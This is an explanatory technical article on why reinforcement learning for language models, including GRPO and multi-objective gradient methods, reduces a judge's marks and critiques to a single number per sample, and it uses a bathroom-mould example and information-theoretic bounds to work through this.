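# The final scalar bottleneck in reinforcement learning from rich feedback

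## How does feedback on an answer change a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rated actions more likely. Developers apply it to language models late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. The actions are then the model's own answers, which a person, a program or another model rates.

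The judge can often supply much more than a grade. A programming environment can return an error message, and a second language model can check an answer against a dozen criteria or explain in a paragraph what is wrong with it. But the standard algorithms use a single number, or "scalar", for each answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls scalar rewards an "information bottleneck". Understanding what that could mean requires knowing how a judgement about a piece of text changes a model's weights.

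### Policy, sample and reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning the model is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

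$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1. The field's formulas use log-probabilities because logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is easier to work with.

A sample, or rollout, is one answer drawn from the policy, or one whole run for an agent that calls tools. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, and training depends on these differences because the algorithm learns by comparing samples. The reward $R(x,y)$ is the number a judge assigns to a sample.

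### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average reward over everything the policy might write. For one prompt that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since it runs over every possible answer. Nor can anyone differentiate a person's verdict, or the result of a software test, with respect to the weights of the model that wrote the answer. The policy gradient gets round both difficulties. Only the probabilities in the sum depend on $\theta$, and calculus gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, so

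$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is again an average over the policy's own answers, and a handful of samples can estimate it.

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sample's score vector. It has one entry for every weight in the model, and it points in the direction that makes the sample more likely. A small step along it raises the probability of that answer, and a small step the other way lowers it. ("Score" is a statistician's term here and has nothing to do with marks.)

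Raw rewards make a noisy multiplier. If a judge gives every answer something between 7 and 9, each sample pushes its own probability up, and the useful signal lies in the small differences between the pushes. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, typically an average reward. What remains is the advantage, $A = R - b$, which is positive for answers better than usual and negative for the rest. With $G$ samples and a step size $\alpha$, the update becomes

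$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

A policy-gradient update multiplies each sample's score vector by the sample's advantage, adds up the results and moves the weights a little in the direction of the sum. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the main policy-gradient algorithms as variations on this update.

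Suppose a policy has one weight and two possible answers, "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" with probability $1-p$, and a logistic curve turns the weight into $p$. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the score for such a unit, which is $1-p$ after a "yes" and $-p$ after a "no". Suppose also that $p$ is 0.25, the step size is 1, and the judge gives "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. Without a baseline, a "yes" moves the weight by 0.75 and a "no" leaves it unchanged. With a baseline of 0.25, the average reward, a "yes" moves the weight by 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a "no" moves it by (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625, so both samples make "yes" more likely. The average movement is 0.1875 with or without the baseline, but the baseline reduces the variance from about 0.105 to 0.047, so the same number of samples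 gives a steadier estimate.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ leaves the average update unchanged because a policy's probabilities always add up to one, so the score vectors, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero. They still sum to zero when all of them are multiplied by the same $b$. This argument holds only if the baseline does not depend on the answer it is applied to, which Williams made a condition of the method.

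### From REINFORCE to GRPO

Williams called his rule REINFORCE, an abbreviation of its formula, which multiplies a step size, the reward minus a baseline, and what is now called the score. In the networks he studied, every unit received the same reward value, and in tasks lasting several steps, the reward came only at the end.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written reward program with human judgement. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a second network to the answers and trained the policy on that network's predictions. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward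 formula.

Developers of language models took over this recipe, at first mostly with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from a value function, a further network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward still to come at each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with that network. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

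$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this same $A_i$. With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model from the same company.

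The group average does not quite meet Williams's condition, because it includes each answer's own reward. The effect is small, since Lambert shows that leaving that reward out of the average multiplies the difference from the mean by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. For a group of 64, this is an increase of about 1.6%.

Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects. If a checker passes four of eight answers, the passing answers get an advantage of +1 and the failures get −1. If it passes only one, that answer gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. Subtracting the mean alone would have given the passing answers +0.5 in the first group and +0.875 in the second, so the division widens the gap considerably. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division because it favours prompts on which nearly all answers agree. As a reason to keep it, he notes that a model may have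 the most to learn from a hard problem that only one sample in many solves. When all eight answers get the same reward, their differences from the mean are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore trains only on groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

The full GRPO objective has other parts, but none uses further information from the judge. It averages over the tokens of each answer. It limits the update once the policy has moved a set distance from the version that produced the samples, which matters only when the algorithm takes several steps on one batch. It also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Many later users drop this penalty. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, drops it but keeps the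 mean and standard deviation unchanged.

### What a judge can return

Feedback formats differ greatly in how much they can express. The least expressive is a pass-or-fail result, such as whether a final number matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests.

A preference between two answers can separate them even when both would pass, or when "pass" has no clear meaning, as with two condolence letters. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores. But a comparison is a fact about a pair, and the update needs a reward for each answer. A reward model supplies it. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r$, for a prompt and an answer. Its training assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference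 between their numbers:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-reward answer, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the chances unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. Once trained, the reward model can rate any number of new answers without human input. Developers can also skip this training and prompt an ordinary language model to judge answers, for instance by rating them from 1 to 10.

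A reward vector contains a sample's reward for each objective. A developer may want to score an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since a refusal can be harmless but unhelpful.

Rubrics go further by fitting the criteria to the prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a rubric as a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met, so a pass-or-fail grade is a rubric with one criterion. Its rubrics for medical and scientific questions had 7 to 20 criteria. Rubrics in the datasets of *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones, and eighteen yes-or-no marks have more than 260,000 possible combinations. The judge still checks only the criteria that the rubric's author thought to include. Rezaei and colleagues give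 the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acids also gets full marks.

A critique is feedback in words, with no fixed list of criteria. In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, a programming environment returns a division-by-zero error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. In another, a model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback on its attempt is "Don't include n." This comes close to showing which part of the program to change, which a bare "fail" would not do.

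This ranking compares how much information each format can hold and does not measure reliability. A fluent critique from a poor judge may be less useful than an accurate pass or fail.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose someone asks a language model, "How do I get rid of mould on my bathroom wall?", and it produces four answers, W, X, Y and Z. A judge scores each answer on accuracy, completeness and safety, giving 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and adds a one-sentence critique.

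| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | The cleaning advice is right, but nothing here explains how to keep the mould from coming back. |
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | Cleaning and prevention are both covered, but mould comes from damp air, not from dry air as the second paragraph claims. |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | The facts and steps are all there, but the reader should open a window before spraying bleach. |
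| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | Painting over mould does not remove it, and the answer leaves out both cleaning and ventilation. |

The marks distinguish all four answers, but only the critiques show that X's mistake is in its second paragraph and that one more sentence would fix Y. The training algorithm has a score vector for each answer and needs an advantage to multiply it by. How much of the judge's twelve marks and four one-sentence critiques reaches the weights?

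## Why does rich feedback end as one number per sample?

Four numbers reach the weights, one for each answer. To see why, write $s_i$ for the score vector of sample $i$, which shortens the policy-gradient update to

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, s_i .$$

Each score vector $s_i$ depends only on the prompt, the answer's text and the model's current weights, so the training software could compute it before the judge reads the answers. The feedback affects the update only through the advantages. Two judges who write different critiques and give different marks therefore produce identical updates if their verdicts lead to the same $A_1, \dots, A_G$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat everything between the raw feedback and "the scalar that weights each policy-gradient step" as one pipeline. *Decision-Focused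 On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) notes the same property in a different field, where the learner observes only the cost of the decision it made.

The samples determine the directions in which the weights can move, and the feedback determines how far they move along each one, forwards or backwards. Suppose the ideal answer to the mould question would recommend an extractor fan, and none of the four sampled answers mentions one. A judge can point this out in five words, but no combination of the four score vectors specifically favours answers that recommend a fan. Making a sampled answer less likely frees some probability, but that probability spreads over everything else the model might write, whether or not it mentions a fan.

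### The tie between W, X and Y

With equal weights, the marks add up to 2 for W, X and Y and to 1 for Z. The average is 1.75, so the advantages are +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75, and the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{4}\left(0.25\, s_W + 0.25\, s_X + 0.25\, s_Y - 0.75\, s_Z\right).$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn these advantages into +0.58 and −1.73 and leave the pattern as it is.

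W's missing advice on prevention, X's wrong cause and Y's bleach in a closed room don't affect the coefficient, and training makes all three answers more likely, faults included. The update would have been the same if a second judge had found W inaccurate, X unsafe and Y incomplete, or if a judge had given the original marks without any critiques.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to write image captions, proves that when GRPO adds several rewards before normalising, captions with equal totals are "indistinguishable to the optimizer", whatever their separate rewards were. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), a judge marks each answer on five to ten weighted criteria, but the optimiser receives only the weighted sum and no separate gradient for each criterion. Even without a rubric, two chains of reasoning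 with quite different logical errors can receive the same reward, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which distinguishes some answers with equal totals but still produces one advantage per answer.

### Keeping a separate gradient for each objective

A developer might try to avoid the tie by never adding up the marks. Each criterion would have its own advantages and its own gradient, and the algorithm would combine the gradients afterwards, once it had measured whether they agree. Let $A_{ik}$ be the advantage of sample $i$ on objective $k$. The gradient for that objective is

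$$g_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} A_{ik}\, s_i .$$

Every objective uses the same score vectors, because they all concern the same texts from the same policy. Now multiply each gradient by some number $c_k$ and add them:

$$\sum_k c_k\, g_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \Big(\sum_k c_k A_{ik}\Big)\, s_i .$$

The bracket is a single number for sample $i$, so any method that outputs a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients still gives each sample one coefficient, however it sets the $c_k$.

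Fixed weights are the simplest case. Projection looks more promising. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ negative. Their method then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\, g_1 .$$

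Adding the two and collecting terms shows that the surgery produces a weighted sum of the original gradients, $c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2$, with weights $c_1 = 1 - (g_1 \cdot g_2)/\lVert g_1\rVert^2$ and $c_2 = 1 - (g_1 \cdot g_2)/\lVert g_2\rVert^2$. When the gradients conflict, both weights are larger than 1, and the shorter gradient gets the larger weight.

A third approach uses the MGDA algorithm, which chooses non-negative weights $c_k$ that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the gradients, $\sum_k c_k g_k$, as short as possible. If the result is not zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective at once. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies MGDA to training a language model to be helpful and harmless. It first divides each gradient by its length or squared length, so that an objective with a small gradient does not dominate.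 This changes only the $c_k$ in the formula.

*MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these methods with one definition, a linear combination of the objectives' gradients whose coefficients may be negative and may change at every step. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) also writes such updates as a matrix of gradients multiplied by a list of weights.

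The $c_k$ can depend on every answer in the batch because the inner products do, which makes the methods more flexible than a fixed weighting, as the mould example shows. For simplicity, the table assumes that the four score vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, although real ones overlap.

| Combination | $c$ for accuracy | $c$ for completeness | $c$ for safety | W | X | Y | Z |
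|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Projection | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.33 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.25 | −0.92 |
| Shortest vector | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

Both methods give safety more weight because its gradient conflicts with the other two. Y is the only answer that fails on safety, and its coefficient changes from positive to negative, which changes what the model learns from this batch. But a judge could have produced the last row without gradient surgery by weighting the three criteria 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44 before adding up the marks. W and X are tied in every row, and the critiques don't affect any of the rows.

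The projection row also depends on chance, because with more than two objectives, Yu and colleagues' method compares each one with the others in random order. The row shows the result when the method compares accuracy and completeness with each other before comparing either with safety. In the opposite order, Y's coefficient is +0.08.

Choosing the coefficients well can still improve results considerably. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a gradient for each of two rewards and shows that the combined update is a weighted sum of the two gradients, with scalar coefficients recalculated at every step. Starting from a model with 4 billion parameters, the method beat the best competitor on each measure by 0.415 points for helpfulness and 0.446 for harmlessness. The competitors averaged about 5.2 for helpfulness and 6.5 for harmlessness.

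Combining gradients instead of rewards doesn't guarantee that every objective improves, however. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared five methods that combine rewards with four that combine gradients, training models to be accurate, concise and clear. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method, of both kinds, while the answers became shorter and clearer. On a newer Qwen3 model of similar size, most of the same methods improved all three. The choice of model seems to have mattered more here than whether the methods combined rewards or gradients.

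### Clipping, the KL penalty and the optimiser

GRPO limits each update by clipping and penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model, but neither adds feedback from the judge. The penalty is called KL after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With a typical limit of 20%, a token in an answer with a positive advantage is no longer pushed up once its probability has risen by more than that, for instance from 0.50 to 0.61. Tokens in the same answer can therefore have different multipliers. But these multipliers depend only on the advantage and on how far the policy has already moved, so two judges whose verdicts give the same advantages still cause the same updates. Lu and Jiang describe clipping as removing some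 terms from the update and adding none.

Fang and colleagues' method is a partial exception because it clips each objective separately. A token's probability may have reached its clipping limit for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, so the update can depend on the signs of the separate advantages as well as their weighted sum. The formula above holds exactly on the first step with a fresh batch, because no token's probability has changed yet.

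The KL penalty also pulls on the weights, but that pull is the same whatever the judge wrote. This is clearest when all the answers in a group succeed or all fail. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that only the KL term is left in that case. The model then moves back towards the reference model, even if the judge wrote four detailed critiques.

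Most training runs also pass the gradient through Adam, an optimiser that rescales the change to each weight according to the past gradients at that weight, so the final step is no longer an exact combination of this batch's score vectors. But as Liu and colleagues emphasise, Adam receives only the combined gradient. It therefore cannot recover marks that the combination has already merged, and its rescaling can even undo a balance that the $c_k$ were meant to set.

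### Where the rule fails

Some training methods do let more of the feedback through, which is why the claim says "usually" and not "always".

An algorithm can give each token its own coefficient. If a judge objects to X's second paragraph, the algorithm could then make that paragraph less likely and the rest of the answer more likely. This feedback is finer but still numerical. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that turning a critique into rewards for stretches of text still reduces the words to the same kind of signal that ordinary reinforcement learning uses.

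Methods can also supply separate feedback on words that the policy did not choose, which GRPO cannot do. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives GRPO's gradient with respect to the raw values that the model gives each token in the vocabulary and then converts into probabilities. Each token's gradient is a shared coefficient multiplied by the token's target minus its probability, where the target is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other. Suppose that, in X's claim that "dry" air caused the mould, the policy gave "dry" a probability of 0.5, "damp" 0.3 and "cold" 0.2. With X's advantage of +0.25 as the coefficient, the gradient is +0.125 for "dry", -0.075 for "damp" and -0.05 for "cold", so the correct word, "damp", becomes less likely. A negative advantage would raise both "damp" and "cold", in the same ratio of three to two. Self-distillation can set a separate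 target for every word in the vocabulary, so it could raise "damp" alone.

An auxiliary loss adds a direction to the update that the sampled answers do not supply. In one of Song and colleagues' methods, the model also learns to predict the critique. The gradient of that loss is the score vector of the critique's words, so a different critique gives a different update even if the reward is the same. Shen and colleagues place pure distillation outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces the goal of maximising expected reward.

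A developer can also put the critique into the prompt and have the model try again. This changes the policy's answers and therefore their score vectors, but it does not necessarily improve the first attempt. Song and colleagues rewarded both attempts, then tested the model without feedback. On two of three puzzle tasks, its accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO. On the third, it was 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for GRPO, so the effect seems to vary a great deal with the task.

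Finally, an algorithm can treat the objectives differently at different places in the network. *Just Pick a Sign* (Chen, Luong and colleagues, 2020) does this for tasks that include recognising attributes of faces in photographs. Wherever the objectives' gradients disagree in sign, the method randomly keeps either the positive values or the negative ones. If one objective's gradient is +7 and another's is −3, it keeps the +7 with a probability of 70%. No single $c_k$ describes the result, because an objective can count at one place and drop out at another. Running a separate Adam for each objective would have a similar effect, since each would rescale its objective's gradient using that gradient's own history. With either method, the judge still contributes one number per sample for each objective, and the algorithm doesn't use the words of the critique.

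### Slower learning and a changed goal

Where the rule does hold, some of what the single number leaves out returns over many samples and some never does.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains why a policy gradient estimated from a few samples is noisy. An answer's score vector is a sum of terms, one for each of its thousands of tokens, and the advantage multiplies every term, even though most of the tokens had nothing to do with the reward. These irrelevant tokens appear in both good and bad answers, so their contributions cancel only when averaged over many samples.

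Suppose half of the policy's mould answers tell the reader to open a window, that these answers, and no others, earn the safety mark, and that the other two marks are coin flips. The advice then raises an answer's total by one point on average. In a group of four answers, two with the advice and two without, the standard error of the difference in average totals is 0.71, and in about one group in seven the answers with the advice have an average total no higher than the others. With 400 answers, the standard error falls to 0.07. Training makes the advice more common even though the algorithm receives only the totals.

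Learning from one number per sample can be very slow. Song and colleagues show that, when rewards are sparse early in training, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient can take on the order of one divided by the success rate in samples, or about a thousand if one answer in a thousand succeeds. How much a model learns this way therefore depends partly on how many samples it gets. But a developer who wants the highest weighted total loses nothing in the long run by combining each sample's marks into a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses this identity to set up its training objective.

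More samples do not break the tie between W, X and Y. A policy that writes only these three has an average reward of 2, whether it always writes the same one or mixes them. A larger sample only estimates that average more precisely.

Lu and Jiang analyse an idealised training step that multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\eta$ the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Tied answers get the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. If W, X, Y and Z each start at 25%, repeated steps drive Z towards zero and the others towards a third each. Y, the answer with bleach in a closed room, becomes more common, and the share of answers that pass on safety falls from 75% towards 67%.

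Lu and Jiang prove that a small step changes the average mark on a criterion by roughly $\eta$ times the covariance between that criterion's marks and the totals. With the four answers equally likely, the covariance is +0.125 for accuracy, +0.125 for completeness and −0.0625 for safety, which predicts the fall in safety. The step makes Z less likely because Z has the lowest total, but Z passes on safety, so the average safety mark falls. Using more samples makes this decline more certain.

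In a real network, the odds between tied answers still drift, because answers share weights and an ordinary gradient step favours whichever tied answer was already more common. This drift doesn't depend on which fault the judge found. If the policy sometimes writes an answer that meets all three criteria, that answer's total of 3 beats the others and training can move towards it. The tie does most damage when such answers are very rare, or when the criteria conflict so that no answer can meet them all.

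The developer can break the tie by changing the weights. Counting accuracy four times, completeness twice and safety once gives W, X, Y and Z totals of 5, 3, 6 and 1, but then Y scores highest despite failing on safety. Counting safety twice and the others once puts Y level with Z, below W and X. Each weighting is a judgement about which faults are worse, and training will follow that judgement no matter how many samples it uses. If the developer considers the three faults equally bad, the original tie was correct and discarded no information that mattered. But if no amount of accuracy and completeness should make up for unsafe advice, equal weights set the wrong goal, and the developer needs other weights or a rule that is not a weighted sum.

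## How much can a model learn from one number per sample?

Information theory limits how fast a model can learn from a judge's verdicts. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less. If a policy passes a test with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

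bits. That is a full bit when the policy passes half the time, only 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%, and nothing if it always fails or always passes.

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information and a failure provides about 0.01, but 99% of attempts fail. In supervised training, a developer gives the model a correct answer to imitate, so the model can learn from that answer without first having to produce it. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) proves, for a simplified task, that one such answer supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the pass rate.

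| Pass rate | Average bits from one pass or fail | Bits from one correct answer to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

Somebody has to supply the correct answer, though. A developer who finds it by sampling from a policy with a 1% pass rate needs about a hundred attempts, so the 6.6 bits come to about 0.07 bits per attempt.

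### Does a long gradient carry more information?

Counting one number per sample may seem misleading, because the resulting update has an entry for every weight in the model. The researchers Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora debated online whether such a long vector must carry more information than the reward that multiplies it.

The AI company Thinking Machines gives a short proof that it doesn't, at least about what the judge wants, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Let $R$ be the judge's unknown standard, $s$ a sample's score vector and $A$ its advantage, so that the sample contributes $g = A\,s$ to the update. Write $I(a;b)$ for the number of bits that $a$ reveals about $b$, given everything that has happened in training so far. Then

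$$I(g;R) \;\le\; I\big((s,A);R\big) \;=\; I(A;R \mid s) \;\le\; H(A).$$

The first step holds because multiplying two quantities cannot add information. The second holds because the score vector does not depend on the judge. The remaining term, the advantage, can't carry more information than its entropy $H(A)$, the average surprise in its value.

The long vector contains a lot of information, but it is about what the policy wrote. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit on average, even if the question is a page long. The wording of the question determines what that bit is about. If two answers about bathroom mould differ only in whether they tell the reader to open a window, a difference in their rewards is specific evidence about that advice. If they differ in fifty ways, the same difference in reward reflects the combined effect of all fifty.

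Another participant in the debate, Rishabh Agarwal, objected that a success with odds of one in a million should change the weights more than a success with odds of one in ten. The rare success does carry more information, 19.9 bits compared with 3.3. The one-bit limit applies to the average over all attempts, which is about 0.00002 bits at odds of one in a million. GRPO already accounts for rarity to some extent by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a lone success in a group of 64 an advantage of 7.9.

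A group of $G$ samples supplies at most $G$ times as much information as one sample, and often less. Suppose a problem has exactly one right answer and eight samples contain only three different final answers. Either one of the three is right or none is, so the checker can return only four patterns of passes and failures, and the whole group carries at most 2 bits. More generally, *sft v rl* proves that a group with $M$ different final answers to such a problem carries at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits.

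This limit depends on how the reinforcement learning is set up. Susan Zhang pointed out in the same debate that it comes from giving one pass or fail per sample, and that rewarding individual tokens could raise it in proportion to the sample's length. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that learns to predict what its environment will do could learn more from each attempt.

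### Groups without signal

GRPO cannot always use even the little information that passes and failures carry. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update from a group in which $k$ of $G$ samples pass is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ is the average score vector of the passing samples and $\bar s_{-}$ that of the failing ones. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight samples pass, 0.33 when one does, and zero when all eight get the same result. This last case, which they call a silent group, has probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight samples, that is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, but 43% at a pass rate of 10% and 92% at 1%.

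Real problem sets contain many prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with published pass rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They calculated that 59% of groups would be silent with four samples, 44% with eight and 17% with 64. About 11% of the problems had the same result in all 64 attempts, and they count these as silent at every group size. This slightly overestimates the share of silent groups, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in 64 attempts.

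Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, measured how often groups gave no signal during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, drawing samples in groups of four. They found that 83% of samples received no reward and 74% of groups gave no signal. If every exercise had kept the same 17% pass rate throughout, the formula would predict no signal in about 48% of groups. The much higher figure suggests that the successes were concentrated on the easy exercises or late in training.

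*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys the remedies. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples new ones. GRESO skips prompts that it predicts will be silent. RL-ZVP gives silent groups a nonzero advantage, based on how uncertain the policy was about each token. Resampling takes many samples when successes are rare. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 samples, to get one usable group. Even so, in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, each with its own one-weight policy, resampling improved the hardest problems fastest, though it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

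If the policy never solves a problem, resampling will not find a success, and skipping the problem saves computation but teaches the policy nothing. The policy's token uncertainty depends only on the policy, so it adds no information about the judge's criteria. But eight failed programs can fail for eight different reasons, and a judge who returned marks or critiques could distinguish them.

### Ten marks and their total

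Ten yes-or-no marks have 1,024 possible combinations, so they can carry up to 10 bits. Their sum, with equal weights, has only 11 possible values, from 0 to 10, and carries at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits. It usually carries less, because middle totals are the most common. If each mark is an independent coin flip, the total carries about 2.7 bits on average. A total of 5 could come from any of 252 combinations.

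Preserving all 10 bits in a single number wouldn't help. A developer could do it by weighting the criteria 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which gives every combination its own total. But GRPO does not decode the total back into marks, and the model would learn the wrong priorities because the last criterion counts for more than the other nine put together.

So counting bits can overstate how much a model can learn from a finer reward. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few of them (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

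### How small a change is enough?

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, the change it makes to a model should fit into very little space. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, offers a way to check. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the model and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor and $A$ is a matrix, no longer the advantage. The small matrices $A$ and $B$ form an adapter, whose rank is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row.

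Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems from MATH, with 32 samples per problem. At one bit per sample, the run supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter should have more than enough capacity. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each adapter size and for full training, in which every weight can change. On both MATH and GSM8K, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise. Another experiment, with a Qwen model on a larger, harder problem set, also showed almost no difference between adapter sizes. In supervised training, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once they had seen enough data.

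The result fits the bit count but doesn't confirm it. Small adapters might also suffice because the model already has most of the skill and needs only a small adjustment, however much information the reward supplies. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford course project by Gernitis, tries to separate the two explanations by varying the amount of feedback. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one reward per answer, one per reasoning step and one per token, using five adapter ranks and full training, for a total of 54 runs. If bits determined the required adapter size, the denser rewards should have needed a higher rank.

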